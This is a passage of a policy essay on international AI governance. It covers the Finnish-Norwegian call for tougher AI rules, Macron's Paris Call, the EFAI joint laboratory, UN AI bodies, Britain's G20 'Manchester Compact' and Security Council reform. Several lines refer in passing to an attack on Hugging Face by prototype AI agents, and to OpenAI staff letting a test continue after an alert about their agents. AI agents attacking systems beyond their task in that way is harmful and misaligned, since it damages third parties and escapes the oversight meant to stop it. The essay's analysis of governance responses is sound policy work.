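None of the five permanent members signed the call at its launch. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that Britain still had not signed the next day, when campaigners were urging it to. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence. Three elected members of the Council (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) signed, leaving the call's supporters six votes short of the nine they would need there, even without a veto. Of the main chip suppliers, the Netherlands signed but South Korea did not.

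The signatories make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

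The first demand is oddly addressed to companies, since only governments can meaningfully make a test mandatory, and the call leaves open which governments should do so. It also concerns testing before deployment, so it would not have covered the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Meeting when a model crosses a threshold

The proposed institution's power to convene states is the most original part of the call. The Council can already meet quickly, since its president must call a meeting when any member asks for one, but asking for a meeting about an American model looks like an accusation against the United States. An automatic trigger would avoid this and could bring in states that are not on the Council.

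States might meet after an event like OpenAI's August announcement that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. But OpenAI set that threshold itself, and if states meet only when a company reports that its model is dangerous, companies have a reason to report less. The institution would need its own testers, or access to national ones such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and the right to examine models before release.

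The call does not specify what states would do after meeting. They might only exchange information, which would still help them patch power grids and hospitals before an attack. To delay the model, they would have to persuade the American or Chinese government. Støre seems to have something like a delay in mind. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he says the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

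Britain and France have moved closer to the group since September. President Macron launched his own declaration on 9 November, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Finnish-Norwegian call among the efforts it builds on. Companies signed this one too, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complains that the declaration lacks enforcement power. A shutdown mechanism also helps only if somebody decides to use it, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert about their agents but let the test continue.

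Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' AI initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and does not mention the call, but it suggests that Britain stayed out because it had its own plan, and probably not because it objected to the call's content.

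### A frontier model built by bridge powers

Middle powers could also build a frontier model together. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies must otherwise either adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Washington's June order to Anthropic shows that the danger of dependence is real. The memo recommends that these "AI bridge powers" pool their compute, energy, talent and data.

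The fullest version of the plan is *Blueprint for multinational AI development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. It rests on two pieces of evidence. The first is that Europe and other bridge powers would probably have enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years if they coordinated what they have, have planned or could soon get. The second is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China.

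The evidence on talent is weaker than it looks, because the 87 counts researchers with a tie to a bridge power, whether or not they would move. It includes a researcher who was born in France and has worked in California for fifteen years, along with one who never left Paris. To recruit those working abroad, a government would have to compete with American salaries and, for many researchers, with American computers. The blueprint suggests that an inspiring enough project could bring some of them home, which has happened in other fields but is hard to rely on.

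The main problem with compute, which the blueprint concedes, is that keeping up would probably take much more investment than catching up once. Coordination is also a problem, because much of the planned capacity in Europe will belong to companies with their own customers, and governments can't pool machines that a company such as Microsoft has already rented out.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission began pooling resources on a smaller scale by launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German firm Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating countries plan to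 add 100 million GPU-hours a year from public computers.

A hundred million GPU-hours is about 11,400 chips running all year. If they are as fast as Nvidia H100s, this is at most about 1% of the computing power Google DeepMind had in late 2025. Running at 40% of top speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is enough to train GPT-4 seven times, but less than a third of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The founders want EFAI to do research beyond large language models, on problems too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities, rather than to compete with the largest labs. EFAI is good evidence that European governments will pool public machines, but it gives little reason to think they could match OpenAI.

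A third competitor would not necessarily make the world safer, because an extra developer near the frontier gives the others another reason to hurry. But the partners' officials would see an unreleased frontier model from the inside, which hardly any government outside the United States and China can do now. That would help them judge what American and Chinese companies tell them.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would avoid the race by being the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would run it jointly, share the benefits and ban such development everywhere else. The proposal set aside the question of whether governments would agree. The later bridge-power plan keeps MAGIC's joint laboratory without its monopoly on development, so it could start without the United States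 and China. But it gives up MAGIC's main safety benefit, which would come from preventing development elsewhere.

### Leverage over the two AI powers

A treaty among middle powers would not bind the United States or China, and earlier treaties that the strongest states ignored are discouraging precedents. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did much better. Most states joined, and for years even some that did not, including the United States, largely avoided using mines. But Russia stayed out, and in 2025 several of its neighbours, including Finland, Estonia and Latvia, decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Those three countries all signed the AI call a year later.

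Supporters of middle-power action reply that these states have other kinds of leverage. The most obvious is over supplies, since no frontier developer can expand for long without Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. However, their governments are poorly placed to use this against Washington. South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch company ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. The Netherlands has mostly used its position at American request, by keeping the most advanced machines out of China. A Dutch refusal to sell would also take effect slowly, because installed machines would keep printing chips as long as someone serviced them.

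Controlling market access is a better way to influence developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in Europe to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice, but Meta refused. The EU did not need an American vote to adopt the rules, and they apply directly to companies, so no government can veto them as a permanent member can veto a Council resolution.

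This approach has two weaknesses. A company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, which also hurts European users. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face either. Europe could try to make access to its market depend on how a company runs its internal tests, but the US government would probably treat that as an EU attempt to regulate American laboratories and might retaliate with tariffs.

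Pooled resources give the least leverage for now. A joint laboratory could reduce its members' dependence on foreign models. It could also make a threat to restrict market access more credible, because the members' citizens would have an alternative. At EFAI's present size, however, that alternative would more likely be a Chinese open-weight model.

### Bodies open to every state

The universal bodies include the United States and China, or are at least open to them, but they can decide much less. The General Assembly created two of these bodies in August 2025, and China has proposed the third.

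| Body | Who takes part | What it can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, at most two of any nationality | The content of its own reports, which summarise evidence and do not prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Nothing binding; the co-chairs publish a summary |
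| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state that wants to join, according to China | Perhaps shared standards and training for its members |

The scientific panel's membership rule is almost the opposite of allocating seats by AI capability. The Secretary-General proposes the experts and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. At most two of the forty members can be American, so the country with most of the world's AI compute has at most a twentieth of the seats. This does little harm when the panel is assessing evidence, since qualified experts from any country can evaluate American research, but it would be a much bigger problem if the panel voted on rules.

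The panel can also move quickly. It published a brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months afterwards, as the General Assembly opened in September. But it has no right to demand records from a company, so it can analyse little beyond what OpenAI, Hugging Face and invited investigators have disclosed. Its mandate also excludes military AI.

The Global Dialogue meets for two days a year, next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. At most, it can directly get governments to listen to the panel and to each other. Climate policy offers a hopeful precedent. The UN's scientific panel on climate published its first assessment in 1990 and states signed a framework treaty in 1992, although emissions kept rising for decades. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called in September for a UN convention on AI, which would be the natural next step, but a convention binds only the states that ratify it.

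China's organisation is the least settled of the three. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai. It is meant to spread AI skills and technology to poorer countries and to align national rules, neither of which requires power over developers. The organisation could still matter if many states adopted Chinese technical standards through it, or if China used it to offer compute and models on terms that American companies don't offer. The current American administration seems very unlikely to join.

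### Pacing and gatekeeping

Countries that are still waiting for frontier AI see a slowdown differently from those that already have it. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Council on 23 September that his government takes calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would end up controlling access. His remark appears in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), a collection of statements from that week.

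The governments in the collection do not form a bloc. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was blunter than Dar, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Milei of Argentina opposed any regulation of AI in advance. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Barbados and South Africa were more concerned with who writes the rules, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have had the chance to shape them. South Africa had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call three days earlier, so a government can want both more control over AI and more of the technology itself.

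The strength of the gatekeeping objection depends on which releases are restricted. Delaying the most expensive closed models would hurt Pakistan fairly little, since older and cheaper ones remain available. Limiting the release of open weights would hurt it far more, because a poor country can run and adapt these models without anyone's permission. Developing countries therefore have the most reason to resist the measure that does most against misuse, and many of them would side with China against it.

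The Finnish-Norwegian signatories seem to have anticipated this. They promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access, and ask that every region get scientific capacity and trusted testing, but they do not promise compute or money. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, was more specific, backing a proposed fund to build AI capacity. She also linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the world's largest producer. These states would find a slowdown much easier to accept if it came with such a fund, though someone would have to finance it.

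### The G20 and Britain's presidency

The G20 has nineteen countries plus the European Union and the African Union. It includes all five permanent members, along with Japan, South Korea, Germany, India and Brazil, so the AI powers and most large economies already meet there. The Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates attend only as guests, and Taiwan does not attend.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave more detail of Britain's plans for its 2027 presidency to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

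1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first and last of these are goals that nobody would vote against and no inspector could check. The second and third could become rules, and they overlap with what Altman, Amodei and the Finnish-Norwegian signatories have asked for. Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Writing the first draft of a testing standard may be the most useful thing Britain can do, because the work needs expertise more than compute.

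The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block wording it dislikes, which in effect gives the G20 more vetoes than the Council. Members have less reason to block a text, however, because G20 decisions bind no one. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States and China both accepted G20 principles on AI. The principles were vague, and it is difficult to name a company that changed its behaviour because of them.

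The Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in London in April 2009 to coordinate national regulators, is a more encouraging precedent. It cannot issue binding orders, but its members agree to review each other. It also admitted several important financial centres outside the G20, including the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. A similar AI board could admit the missing chip suppliers. But in 2009 the American government wanted the new body, after a financial crisis that began in its own markets.

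The obvious obstacle this time is getting American agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China. Trump promised to resist any attempt to rein in AI a few hours before Burnham spoke at the UN. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* describes the two men as on a collision course.

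Burnham offers Britain as an "honest broker", but he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech (Stan, 2026, *Rise to this moment*). Beijing may therefore see Britain as working for the United States. Britain's own position is also unfinished. In October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far domestic rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

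The host of a G20 summit also has some control over who attends. Trump said in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the meeting in Miami. Britain could not safely exclude the United States or China, since an agreement on frontier AI would be another middle-power declaration if either were missing.

### More permanent seats on the Council

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, have campaigned together for permanent seats since 2004. Their draft resolution of 2005 would have enlarged the Council from 15 members to 25, with six new permanent seats, one for each of them and two for Africa. The new permanent members would not have used a veto until a review at least fifteen years later. The African Union has held since 2005 that Africa should have five elected seats and at least two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as any member has one.

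The case for these seats is based on representation, not AI. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members but no permanent seat, and India has more people than any other country. It is a separate question whether adding the candidates would also make the Council's membership better match the distribution of AI capability.

| Seat | What it would add on AI |
| --- | --- |
| Germany | A modest number of notable models, and the mirrors in ASML's machines |
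| Japan | Key chipmaking materials and equipment |
| India | Many chip designers and a very large market |
| Brazil | A large market and reserves of rare earths |
| Two African states | Minerals such as cobalt and platinum-group metals, depending on which states Africa chose |

The four candidates would add little compute to an enlarged Council, because the United States and China already have most of it. The small remainder is spread across the candidates, Britain, France, Russia, the Gulf states and everyone else. Germany and Japan would bring in useful parts of the chip supply chain, but not the parts with the fewest suppliers.

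Uniting for Consensus, a group that includes Italy, Pakistan and South Korea, opposes new permanent seats and wants more elected ones, some with longer terms. Its members are motivated mostly by regional rivalry with the G4. More elected seats would let South Korea and the Netherlands serve more often, so the plan might represent countries important to the chip industry better than the G4's would.

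New vetoes would make agreement harder. In the earlier formula for a text's chance of passing, *a*(1 − *q*)³, six more vetoes raise the exponent from 3 to 9. If half of all texts are acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, and each other permanent member blocks 20% for unrelated reasons, the chance falls from about 26% to about 7%. If each blocks only 5%, it falls from about 43% to about 32%. The G4's version, which puts the new vetoes on hold, avoids this loss for at least fifteen years. The African Union accepts the risk because it sees a permanent seat without a veto as second-class, which is a fair complaint given that France has a veto.

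Better representation could still help with AI in one respect, by making governments more willing to enforce the Council's rules. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would depend on 193 governments to enforce it, including those that, like India, object to the Council making general law. If India and two African states had permanent seats, more governments might treat such rules as partly their own. That would improve compliance in Lagos or Mumbai, where someone might misuse an open-weight model, but it would do almost nothing about a laboratory in San Francisco.

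Any of these plans needs a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members must ratify. China opposes a seat for Japan. Even the only successful enlargement took twenty months to enter into force after the General Assembly voted for it in December 1963. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would more than quadruple in twenty months.
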